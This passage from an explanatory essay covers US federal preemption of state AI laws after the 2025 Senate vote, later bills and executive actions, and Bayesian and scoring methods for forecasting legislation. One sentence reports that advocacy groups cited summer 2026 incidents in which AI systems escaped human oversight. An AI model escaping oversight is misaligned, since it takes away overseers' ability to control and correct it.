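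Suppose one chamber passes 1,000 bills, 800 with broad support and 200 on party lines, and 240 of the first group and 40 of the second become law. About 86% of the new laws had broad support, but 70% of the broadly supported bills failed. In this invented example, broad support raises a bill's chance of becoming law from 20% to 30%, a much smaller gain than the 86% figure suggests.

The lack of a recorded vote in the second chamber is a weak predictor of whether a bill will become law. Clinton and Lapinski found that only 5.5% of the bills enacted from 1891 to 1994 had a recorded vote in both chambers. The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by agreement, without a recorded vote, and this moved the bill further than 419 recorded votes moved the Email Privacy Act. A willing committee chair or a sponsor in the second chamber's leadership is probably a better sign than a few dozen more votes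 in the first chamber.

### Do broadly supported laws last?

During the debate over his health care bill, Barack Obama told visitors he would rather have 70 Senate votes for 85% of what he wanted than 52 votes for all of it. A columnist agreed, arguing that a law needs a strong start to survive its early troubles. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan checked this idea against research on what happens to major laws after they pass, and found both good and bad news for Obama.

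*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examined why Congress leaves some significant laws alone and soon amends others, and found that political conditions at the time of enactment made a difference. Laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws written by strong, unified ones, which could protect their policies from later change. A report on a follow-up project, reproduced in the grants database Grantome, found that Congress amended laws passed under divided government sooner.

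If this applied to lopsided votes, near-unanimity would be a mild warning about a law's durability, since a coalition of almost everyone is about as diverse as possible. But near-unanimity doesn't exactly match what Maltzman and Shipan measure. They emphasise divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate, and a bill can win nearly every vote under either unified or divided government. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers when the CAN-SPAM Act passed 97 to 0. Maltzman and Shipan also count an amendment that strengthens a law as a change, so a law that Congress keeps improving would look less durable than one it never revisits.

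Repeal seems to follow a different pattern. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) describes a study of major repeals from 1877 to 2012 that used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. The method estimates the risk that a law will end in a given year if it has lasted until then. Small differences in this risk add up over time. At a hypothetical annual risk of 4%, about 66% of laws would last ten years, compared with about 54% at 6%.

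The study found that repeal becomes more likely as voters remove the coalition that passed a law, as the ideological balance of Congress shifts, and when a unified party takes power after a long time in the minority. A law that nearly everyone supported has some protection against repeal, because a change of majority brings in a party that also voted for it. The two findings are compatible, since broad support may protect a law from repeal while leaving its details open to revision, especially if the sponsors reached agreement by leaving difficult questions vague.

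The CAN-SPAM Act fits that account fairly well, because neither party has seriously tried to repeal it and courts have had to work out what its exception for state laws means. It may also have lasted because the companies it regulates are content with it.

Counting amendments and repeals misses laws that fail because the government doesn't enforce them. The government declined to enforce the TikTok law for a year, but Congress neither amended nor repealed it in that time, so the law would count as durable by either measure.

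## What happened to preemption of state AI laws after the 99 to 1 vote?

Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws by early December 2026. But the campaign for one resumed within weeks of the Senate vote of 1 July 2025, and by September 2026 three senators who had voted to remove the moratorium were drafting such a bill.

The Trump administration moved first, proposing in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to take broadband money away from states whose AI laws it found too "burdensome", according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). The Senate had removed a clause based on the same idea earlier that month. By November the administration had not carried out the threat.

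### The defence bill of 2025

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, and members often attach unrelated measures to it because they expect it to become law. On 17 November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders were seeking support for using the bill to ban enforcement of state AI laws. Trump backed the idea the next evening, calling for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes".

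Scalise's colleagues had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether states would get anything in return. Trump was asking for a national standard, but the reports described only a ban. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the ban "a poison pill". Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, told Quinlan that neither John Thune nor Speaker Mike Johnson had done much to promote it yet.

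Preemption's backers also lacked the votes. The defence bill needed 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, unlike the tax bill that had carried the moratorium. The underlying count in July was probably 51 to 54 for removing the moratorium, so at most 46 to 49 senators might have kept it. That left its backers at least 11 to 14 votes short, even if none of their July supporters had changed their minds. A moratorium with nothing attached would therefore have failed even if the 99 to 1 tally had been entirely for show.

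The attempt was over in days. Lawmakers had meant to finish the defence text that week, but Hashim's article in the newsletter Transformer, *Preemption isn’t looking any better second time round*, reported that House text was no longer expected until December and that the rush had already failed. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had thought the attempt unlikely to succeed.

The policy writer Anton Leicht, whom Hashim quotes, thought preemption's supporters had correctly seen that public opinion was turning against AI and that this was their last chance. In *The Night Before Preemption*, Leicht counted at least three initiatives in Congress at the time, along with a draft executive order.

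### An order instead of a law

Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14365, on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in BEAD, the broadband programme at the centre of the Senate fight. The order offered no federal protections in place of the states' own.

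A president can instruct federal agencies but can't repeal a state law. The task force therefore has to persuade judges that a state law breaks the Constitution or conflicts with a federal law. Congress had passed no general AI law that state laws could conflict with. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this argument within days of the signing. Hashim, who favours AI regulation, called the order legally shaky and noted that some Republicans in Congress opposed it too.

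Lawsuits can lead a state to weaken its AI law even without a court ruling. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, one of the broadest state laws. On 14 May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado may have had its own reasons to weaken the law, but a state that expects years of litigation has less reason to keep a strict one.

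Elsewhere the order did little to stop legislation. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them not to do. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent safety audits of the largest AI developers. The White House also fought a bill in Republican-run Utah. Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* argues that the administration had gotten some bills in Democratic states weakened but had made little progress on a federal standard. It also reports that some technology lobbyists had begun to doubt whether David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, was serious about legislation.

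On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The same day, EPIC called the framework light on protection. The framework had no bill and lacked the 60 senators it needed to pass.

On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement, under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. Under the doctrine of implied preemption, courts set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal one even if Congress never mentioned the states. But EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law by itself. In late November the statement was still a proposal, and neither it nor the task force had led to a court ruling on whether state AI laws are preempted.

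### The first offer of federal rules in return

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said in early 2025 that Congress couldn't "preempt something with nothing", and he spent the next year looking for federal rules to replace state AI laws. His effort was helped in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model with unprecedented ability in cyberattacks. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a remarkable shift afterwards among Trump officials who had spent months dismissing such risks and trying to stop states from regulating them.

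On 4 June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with two more members from each party. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the preemption and what the draft offers in exchange.

The draft would have required AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk. It defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. Companies that broke the safety rules would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft also covered incident reports, whistleblowers and outside verification of companies' safety work, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

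In exchange, states would have lost, for three years, the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They would have kept their laws on how people use AI. A document from Trahan's office said that a California law on publishing summaries of training data would be preempted, and that the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". State attorneys general would have enforced the federal version.

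Advocates of AI regulation objected to the draft's preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum and called preemption a "generational mistake". His group had already bought advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock considered the draft the best federal proposal so far on advanced AI, but still harmful on balance because its preemption was so broad.

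Objections also came from the other side. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, labour and civil society groups. Hashim, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, thought none of these groups would decide the matter. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the November election, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too. If so, the draft stalled partly for reasons unrelated to anyone's views on state AI laws.

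### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes it as part of the June framework. The bill would have stopped states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It exempted general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors and states' own purchasing.

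According to a summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026), the bill "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies", so states would lose only the powers that the federal government took up. The government would also get an emergency power to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day.

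This won over at least one critic, Nat Purser, who had voiced concerns about the June draft but praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. In *A deal not worth making*, Hashim recommended a similar trade to advocates of AI safety, in which they would get federal law on the most advanced models in return for preemption on just those issues. He thought such a bill could pass.

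Preemption still did not pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. H.R. 9925, which included a preemption clause, did not get a floor vote that autumn. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that many Democrats considered the bill a nonstarter because of that clause, and that party leaders resented Trahan for bypassing them. Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California said they disliked the bill for the same reason. Brett Guthrie, the Republican committee chairman who had promised after the 99 to 1 vote to keep working for preemption, endorsed part of the bill in October.

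Democrats therefore raised much the same objection to a clause covering three subjects as to one covering nearly everything. Electoral motives surely explain some of this, but Beyer and Jacobs were about to propose strong federal rules of their own, so they weren't simply avoiding the subject until the November election.

### Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar

The Senate talks were more promising for preemption's backers because they involved people who could bring a bill to a vote. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist involved and another person familiar with the talks. Thune, the majority leader, was negotiating with Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat involved.

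The senators were offering more than any earlier proposal had. AI developers would have a legal duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could appeal to a federal court. In return, the bill would override state AI laws, but the senators had published no text, so it was unclear which ones.

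The unresolved dispute was over who would test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported a disagreement over how far the bill should go but called it the most likely route to action that year.

Trump was another obstacle. In *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026), Thune said of the most advanced models, "Guardrails there make sense to me," but Trump saw no need for Congress to act. The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus. A week later, Thune said Trump was "not really dug in" (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Thune had a reason to sound hopeful, because he needed Trump's consent to get Republican votes.

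On 16 September, ARI (2026) and many other groups, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding federal standards, independent testing, and a "strong floor" that left states free to go further. They cited incidents that summer in which AI systems had escaped human oversight. Thirteen days later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the senators in the talks could even introduce a bill before the election.

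### The election and Trahan's turn

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. They took at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to the early count in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Leading the Future, a campaign fund that wants one federal law to override state AI laws, lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina. Its main donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm had pushed for the moratorium in 2025.

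Sixteen days after the election, Trahan published a rewritten FRONTIER Act that used floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws stand. For example, if the federal law gave companies 15 days to report a safety incident and a state gave them 72 hours, the 72-hour deadline would apply. The July version could have barred the state from imposing a new deadline of that kind.

A federal floor, which would let states pass more protective laws, would be hard to administer. A state law might demand faster reports from fewer companies, making it stricter in one respect and weaker in another. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether such a law was "more protective". If the answer differed in each of the 50 states, companies would gain little from a national standard.

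In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (1 December 2026), Trahan says the new version would also place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, require reports of near misses and let the government pause a model. She describes the 2025 moratorium as proof of "how close we have come to disaster", an unusual description of a measure that lost 99 to 1, but a fair one given the underlying count. She credits its defeat with saving the laws of Illinois, California and New York, the same three states whose laws her own June draft would have federalised.

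The demands on states had shrunk at almost every stage:

| Version | State laws it would have overridden | Main federal rules offered |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | Nearly all AI laws, for ten years | None |
| Blackburn-Cruz compromise, June 2025 | AI laws outside the exemptions, for five years | None |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Public safety plans, incident reports, fines |
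| H.R. 9925, July 2026 | New duties for developers in three areas | Outside audits, incident reports, emergency restrictions |
| Trahan's rewrite, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | The same, plus evaluators inside companies and power to pause models |

The industry might have done better by bargaining early. Hashim's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argued in May 2026 that opponents of federal rules may already have passed up the best deal they would ever get.

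Trahan lost her main Republican partner, at least for now, because she moved to a floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that she was still talking to Obernolte but that he had not formally joined the new bill. It lists two other serious proposals by 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from Beyer, Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

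The 2026 defence bill gave supporters of preemption one more chance before January. Some Democrats had feared that Republicans would use the session after the election to force through a bill of their choice. Broadband Breakfast's review on 29 November does not list the defence bill among the year's main attempts at preemption, which suggests that it had no preemption clause. A published final bill without the clause would be stronger evidence, because leaders can add text late.

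### One forecast for the new Congress

The day after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. He expected the bill to set strict safety rules, require the strongest models to pass tests and win approval, and preempt less state law. He thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats, in which case they would need only four Republicans to reach 60. He also thought the industry's poor election results would make members less afraid of it, and that a chastened Trump might sign the bill.

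Part of this was out of date a month later. The leading bills had moved from narrower preemption to no preemption of stricter state laws. That could make a law harder to pass, since preemption is what many Republicans and companies want in return for federal rules. Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium in 2024, said in October that there would be no national framework unless Maria Cantwell became serious about overriding state laws on advanced models.

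Another doubt about Hashim's forecast came two days later, when Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) wrote in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that they expected the party to fracture because its winning candidates were so varied. Hashim had also assumed four Republican votes, but only one Republican had joined any of the three bills. If Trump vetoed the resulting bill, 56 Democrats would need 11 Republicans to override him. Hashim put no probability on his forecast and said that nothing was certain with Trump.

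### What voters were asked

The midterms produced several measures of public opinion on AI, though few bear directly on preemption. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure measures how much the issue mattered to voters, but a voter who was angry about data centres could want Congress to act, the state to act, or both. Transformer's own poll, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford mention, found that voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown in AI, but it doesn't show which level of government they thought should carry it out.

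The local ballot measures on data centres are better evidence that communities want control over what happens near their homes. Voters in ten states decided 41 of them, and the industry lost 40. But a vote about a nearby building is poor evidence of what people think about safety audits for companies in California, and the places that held votes were probably the ones where opposition was already strong.

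The two campaigns described preemption in ways that would probably get different answers from the same people. ARI's advertisements urged Trahan to oppose "a ban on state AI legislation", which makes preemption sound like the loss of a protection, while Trump's phrase about one standard instead of a patchwork makes it sound like simplification. Neither phrase indicates how strict the federal rule would be, so someone who wants strong rules everywhere could consistently oppose the ban and support the single standard.

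A poll question would be more useful if it offered three choices: a national rule that replaces state laws, a national minimum that states may exceed, or state laws alone. Both parties' campaigners have reason to avoid asking it. Trahan ended up supporting the national minimum, and a poll that leaves it out makes her supporters choose between two positions they don't hold.

### Where the 99 went

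The most direct test of what the 99 to 1 vote predicted is how individual senators acted afterward, because they all voted on the same text and some have since taken part in other proposals. Public evidence covers only a few senators.

Cruz is the easiest case, because he was working on another override fourteen months after voting to remove his own moratorium. Thune had kept the moratorium in the tax bill and arranged the votes that ended it. His part in the 2026 talks suggests that he never objected to overriding state laws, but a majority leader often negotiates for others.

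Klobuchar's case is more informative, because she was one of the Democrats who had probably opposed the moratorium sincerely. By September 2026 she was negotiating a bill that would override state laws in return for a duty of care and a power to block models. She had not publicly endorsed overriding state laws, and her statement on the talks was about testing. But she was willing to negotiate on terms that included it, which suggests she did not firmly oppose all preemption.

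Marsha Blackburn, whose amendment removed the moratorium, had accepted a five-year version of it for about a day in June 2025. A year later, the White House was reportedly negotiating to override some state AI laws in exchange for supporting child protection measures on social media and AI, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. The newsletter mentions Blackburn right after describing the talks, and children's online safety is the cause she has worked on longest. She is an obvious person for the White House to approach, but this doesn't show that she agreed to a deal.

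Other senators have kept their positions. Schatz opposed the second moratorium within hours of hearing about it. Schiff's bill leaves stronger state laws in place. Cantwell's framework of October 2026 calls for "constant oversight" of advanced models by government and independent experts, and does not mention preemption.

Seven senators are a small and unrepresentative sample, since senators who write AI bills care more about the subject than the rest. A senator who opposed an empty moratorium in 2025 and considered an override in 2026 may also have learned something from Mythos and a summer of incidents in between.

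Even so, later events support some of the three readings of the vote better than others. If nearly all the senators had shared a stable dislike of preemption, Thune and Cruz would not have been drafting it again, and Klobuchar would have had little reason to join them. The failure of every later attempt doesn't support this reading, because none reached a vote and all needed 60 votes to pass. The second reading, that many Republicans joined a side that had already won, fits Cruz well and probably fits Thune. The third, that senators rejected one text but remained open to its aim, best fits the Democrats who negotiated. Backers of preemption did return with a federal standard attached, as that reading predicted, but Democrats outside the negotiations, mostly in the House, refused the trade.

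Some of the 99 senators will be gone the next time preemption comes up, since at least seven Republican seats changed hands in November. Cantwell, who wrote the amendment with Blackburn, will also replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee in January 2027, and she will decide which AI bills it considers.

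## How much should a forecaster change a forecast after a lopsided vote?

The Senate vote of 1 July 2025 gave forecasters a strong reason to change one prediction but little reason to change most others. On the morning of 30 June, it was sensible to expect the moratorium on state AI laws to become law within days. The next day the Senate removed it from the bill, and the probability of that outcome fell almost to zero. The tally had much less bearing on whether Congress would override state AI laws in some later bill.

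### Weighing the tally

A forecaster can work out how much a tally should count from its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. The calculation uses odds, meaning the chance that a hypothesis is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 75% is odds of 3. Bayes' theorem then gives

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

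Here are two hypotheses about the Senate, with invented numbers. Under the first, senators firmly opposed all preemption, and the chance of a tally like 99 to 1 was 0.5, because a hostile Senate might instead have dropped the clause by voice vote, or a dozen loyal Republicans might have dissented. Under the second, senators were evenly divided, and leaders arranged a united vote once the ban was sure to fail. Leaders don't always manage that, so the chance was 0.4.

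The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.4, or 1.25. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the vote should now put the probability of firm opposition at 56%. A starting estimate of 20% should rise to 24%, and one of 80% should rise to 83%.

The tally seems more impressive than that because it fits firm opposition so well, but it also fits an even split. To move from even odds to 90% confidence in firm opposition, a forecaster needs the tally to be nine times as likely under firm opposition as under an even split. An evenly split Senate would then have to produce such a tally less than about once in 18 times, which is hard to believe because senators had good reasons to leave a losing side at 4 a.m.

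The 0.4 could be too high or too low. If senators mostly vote their views even when the result is settled, 0.1 might be a better estimate, and the probability of firm opposition would rise from 50% to 83%. If Neil Chilson was right that Republican leaders wanted a 100 to 0 vote, the figure could be 0.7. The tally would then be slight evidence against firm opposition, lowering its probability from 50% to 42%.

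A forecaster should also consider more than two explanations for the vote. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls it "a clear rejection" of a decade-long moratorium, but sees lasting pressure to centralise authority. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank that opposed the ban, blames its defeat on drafting flaws and procedural problems. If most senators disliked that text but would have accepted a better one, a 99 to 1 tally was as probable as under firm opposition, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is 1. If firm opposition, dislike of the text and an even split were equally likely beforehand, and the tally had a probability of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 under each, the vote would raise the first two from 33% to 36% each and cut the even split to 29%.

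### Evidence that would have told more

Other kinds of evidence would separate firm opposition from an even split much better. The numbers in this table are also illustrative.

| Evidence | Chance under firm opposition | Chance under an even split | Likelihood ratio | 50% for firm opposition becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 99 to 1 tally | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 56% |
| A private whip count of 51 to 49 the evening before | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 9% |
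| A leading opponent agrees to a compromise, which then fails | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 20% |
| A recorded vote of 52 to 48 on a similar clause | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 6% |
| A recorded vote in which the compromise loses 25 to 75 while its backers still hope to win | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 97% |

A whip count is more useful to a forecaster than a lopsided tally because members answer it while the result is still in doubt. A close recorded vote has the same advantage, and members can't later deny how they voted.

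The compromise between Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz is informative mainly because they negotiated it at all. If nearly every senator had opposed preemption in any form, Blackburn would have had no need to bargain and Cruz would have had nothing to gain. The compromise's failure is harder to interpret because it collapsed when one senator left, and Cruz withdrew it before a vote that could have provided the clearest evidence of firm opposition.

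The reconstructed count of 51 to 54 votes against the ban is weaker evidence than a private whip count because it depends on public statements. If the chance of seeing such a count was 0.2 under firm opposition and 0.5 under an even split, the likelihood ratio is 0.4. Multiplying this by the tally's ratio of 1.25 gives 0.5, so a forecaster who began at 50% for firm opposition would end at 33%.

Multiplying again by 0.25 for the failed compromise would count some of the evidence twice, because Blackburn's behaviour affected both the count and the compromise. But even without that step, the full public record of those days should have left a forecaster less sure of firm opposition than before, although the best-known part of it was evidence for firm opposition.

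### One vote, four forecasts

"Will preemption pass?" bundles together several questions, and the vote informs them to very different degrees.

The vote made it very unlikely that the moratorium text would become law soon, but the margin had little to do with that. A 51 to 49 vote would also have removed the clause from the tax bill, which had a good chance of passing.

The vote was almost no help in predicting whether the industry's aim would return. A well-funded industry can easily try again, and the defeated aim came back in some form after each of the heavy defeats in software patents, copyright and broadcasting. Some forecasters saw this at the time. LawAI, for example, expected preemption to remain a prominent issue even if the 2025 defence bill left it out.

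The vote is also weak evidence of whether preemption could pass in exchange for something. Senators were choosing between keeping state laws and blocking them without a replacement, so none had to say what they would accept in return. Better evidence comes from the 97 to 0 vote for the CAN-SPAM Act, which suggests that such a trade can pass, and from the 2026 talks, which give some idea of the concessions an AI trade would require.

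A forecaster should assign a high probability that the Democrats, and the few Republicans who committed themselves while the count was close, would vote the same way again on a similar text. For the other 48 Republicans, the forecaster should start with their party, their state and the president's position, and adjust only slightly for the vote. Even members with long records can switch, as six Republicans did on Obamacare repeal.

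### How well can anyone predict a bill?

Yano, Smith and Wilkerson (2012), in *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees*, modelled whether bills survive committee, where most of them die. Adding the words of a bill to facts about its sponsor and committee reduced the model's errors.

In *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, Nay (2017) predicted whether bills would become law. Of the nearly 70,000 bills introduced from 2001 to 2015, 2,513 (about 3.6%) did. Nay trained the models on earlier Congresses and tested them on the next one. Context, such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party, predicted better than the text for newly introduced bills, but the text predicted better when the models used the most recent version of each bill. Using both was always best. The text of later versions is probably more predictive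 because committees rewrite bills that somebody with power wants to pass.

Context is no less important when language models make the forecasts. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested the models on 99 AI bills from several countries and states, 38 that had passed and 61 that had failed. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills predicted correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

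| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only whether the bill was a US federal one | 0.86 |
| A language model reading the bill | 0.80 |
| The same, with dated events from before the decision | 0.89 |
| Eight simulated political actors who discuss the bill, plus a summary | 0.96 |

A model that read the bill did worse than a rule that ignored its contents. Adding news of earlier events lifted the model above the rule, but the whole gain came from the 36% of bills with recorded events. The 0.96 is not a fair forecast, because developers trained those models after 64% of the bills had been decided, so the models may have known the outcomes. Le and colleagues also warn that none of these passage scores comes from a fully controlled test, because their records of how they selected bills and models are incomplete.

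Even a score of 0.89 is less useful than it seems when few bills pass. Le and colleagues found 558 bills with AI in the title in the US Congress since 2015, of which 14 became law. A model that correctly identified 89% of the successes and 89% of the failures would flag about 12 of the 14 laws, but also about 60 of the 544 other bills. Only 17% of the bills it flagged would have become law.

Individual members' votes are easier to predict, mostly because party is a good guide. *Framework of Voting Prediction of Parliament Members* (2025) covers more than five million votes from five countries and reports up to 85% precision on individual votes and 84% accuracy on the fate of bills. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) used language models to simulate individual members, given only limited information about each. The models scored about 0.79, where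 1 is perfect.

The AI moratorium vote shows where such methods can go wrong. A rule predicting that Democrats would vote to remove the ban and Republicans would vote to keep it would have been right about 48 of 100 senators, the 47 Democrats and Thom Tillis. On most of that night's other roll calls, a similar party-based rule would have been right about nearly everyone.

### What the margin adds to a base rate

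Of 558 AI bills in Congress, 14 became law, a base rate of 2.5%. That rate is somewhat low because it covers the 2025–26 Congress, which had not finished. It also excludes AI provisions inside larger bills, including the moratorium.

When a bill is already unlikely to pass, a lopsided defeat can't lower the forecast much. If the defeat cut the bill's odds by a factor of five, a forecast of 2.5% would drop to 0.5%, a change of two percentage points. Only a proposal with unusually good prospects can have its forecast drop by much more, and in July 2025 the moratorium's prospects were due to the tax bill.

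Passing one chamber greatly raises a bill's chances of becoming law. At most 41% of measures that the House passed under suspension became law, compared with 3.6% of all introduced bills in Nay's data. No study seems to measure how much a bigger majority adds to those chances. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law and the Email Privacy Act did not, though they passed by almost identical margins. Until someone does such a study, a forecaster should probably treat 99 votes and 75 votes as nearly the same evidence.

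### Scoring the forecasts on preemption

Several public forecasting sites ran questions about the moratorium in the summer of 2025. The usual way to grade the forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) opened on 6 June and closed at 3%. Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) opened on 30 June, the day after the Blackburn-Cruz deal, and later stood at 0.1%. Both forecasts would score almost perfectly, but forecasters made them after the Senate had voted, so they are not evidence of foresight. Metaculus had scheduled its scoring for 4 July, three days too late to reward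 anyone who predicted the collapse.

On Manifold, where people bet with play money, some traders reasoned well but about the wrong obstacle. In the comments under *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?*, one argued that people betting on passage underestimated how hard it would be to get around the Byrd Rule. Betting against passage was right, but the parliamentarian let the provision stay, and it failed because Republicans defected. A Brier score doesn't penalize that mistake, because it compares only the forecast probability with the outcome.

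Forecasters also had trouble deciding what counted as a moratorium. The creator of Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* had to rule on weaker versions while the Senate was rewriting the clause. A penalty of $500 million or less per state would not count as a ban, but one of $40 billion might. The five-year compromise would probably have counted as a no in that market, although it would have given the industry most of what it wanted. It would have counted as a yes on Good Judgment Open, where a moratorium of any length was enough, so the two sites' probabilities were for different events.

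The forecasts made after the vote are more useful, because the 99 to 1 tally was already public. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* asks whether Congress will pass any law that specifically preempts state AI rules, even if it preempts only some of them. Manifold traders put the chance at 38% in November 2025, when Republican leaders were trying to add preemption to the defence bill, and at 24% in March 2026. No such law had passed by 5 December 2026. If none passes before the deadline, the two forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.14 and 0.06, while a constant forecast of 5% would score 0.0025.

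If anything, those traders gave the tally too little weight, or gave too much to the news that leaders were trying again. But one result can't show that 38% was a bad forecast, since events with a 38% chance fail to happen most of the time. The market was also tiny, with a few hundred units of play money traded by November, so one trader could have set the price. The same goes for Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation*, which in December 2025 put the chance of a near-total ban before 2030 at 34%.

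Experts mostly gave predictions without probabilities. LawAI was right about both the defence bill and the continuing fight. The State of AI report predicted in 2025 that Donald Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* explains that support for preemption had survived the Senate vote but "lost its legislative vehicle". The order that followed does not ban state AI laws, so it only partly fulfilled the first half of the prediction, and the second half was unresolved in late 2026. Combining two uncertain events made the prediction bold but hard to grade.

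In Tech Policy Press' *Expert Predictions on What's at Stake in AI Policy in 2026*, Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, forecast that states' power over AI would remain the year's most prominent fight. He also expected industry to unite behind a White House plan that paired preemption with a weakened version of California's law on advanced AI. Preemption did return with transparency rules attached, as he predicted, but the main proposal came from two members of the House, and parts of the industry opposed it.

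### A worked forecast for the end of 2027

The forecast question, as of 5 December 2026, is whether a federal statute barring states from regulating AI developers will become law by 31 December 2027. To count, the statute must expressly stop states from enforcing at least some laws on the development of AI models, including laws stricter than the federal rule. H.R. 9925, the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, would have counted, but Lori Trahan's November rewrite would not because it lets stricter state laws stand. Executive orders and court rulings don't count.

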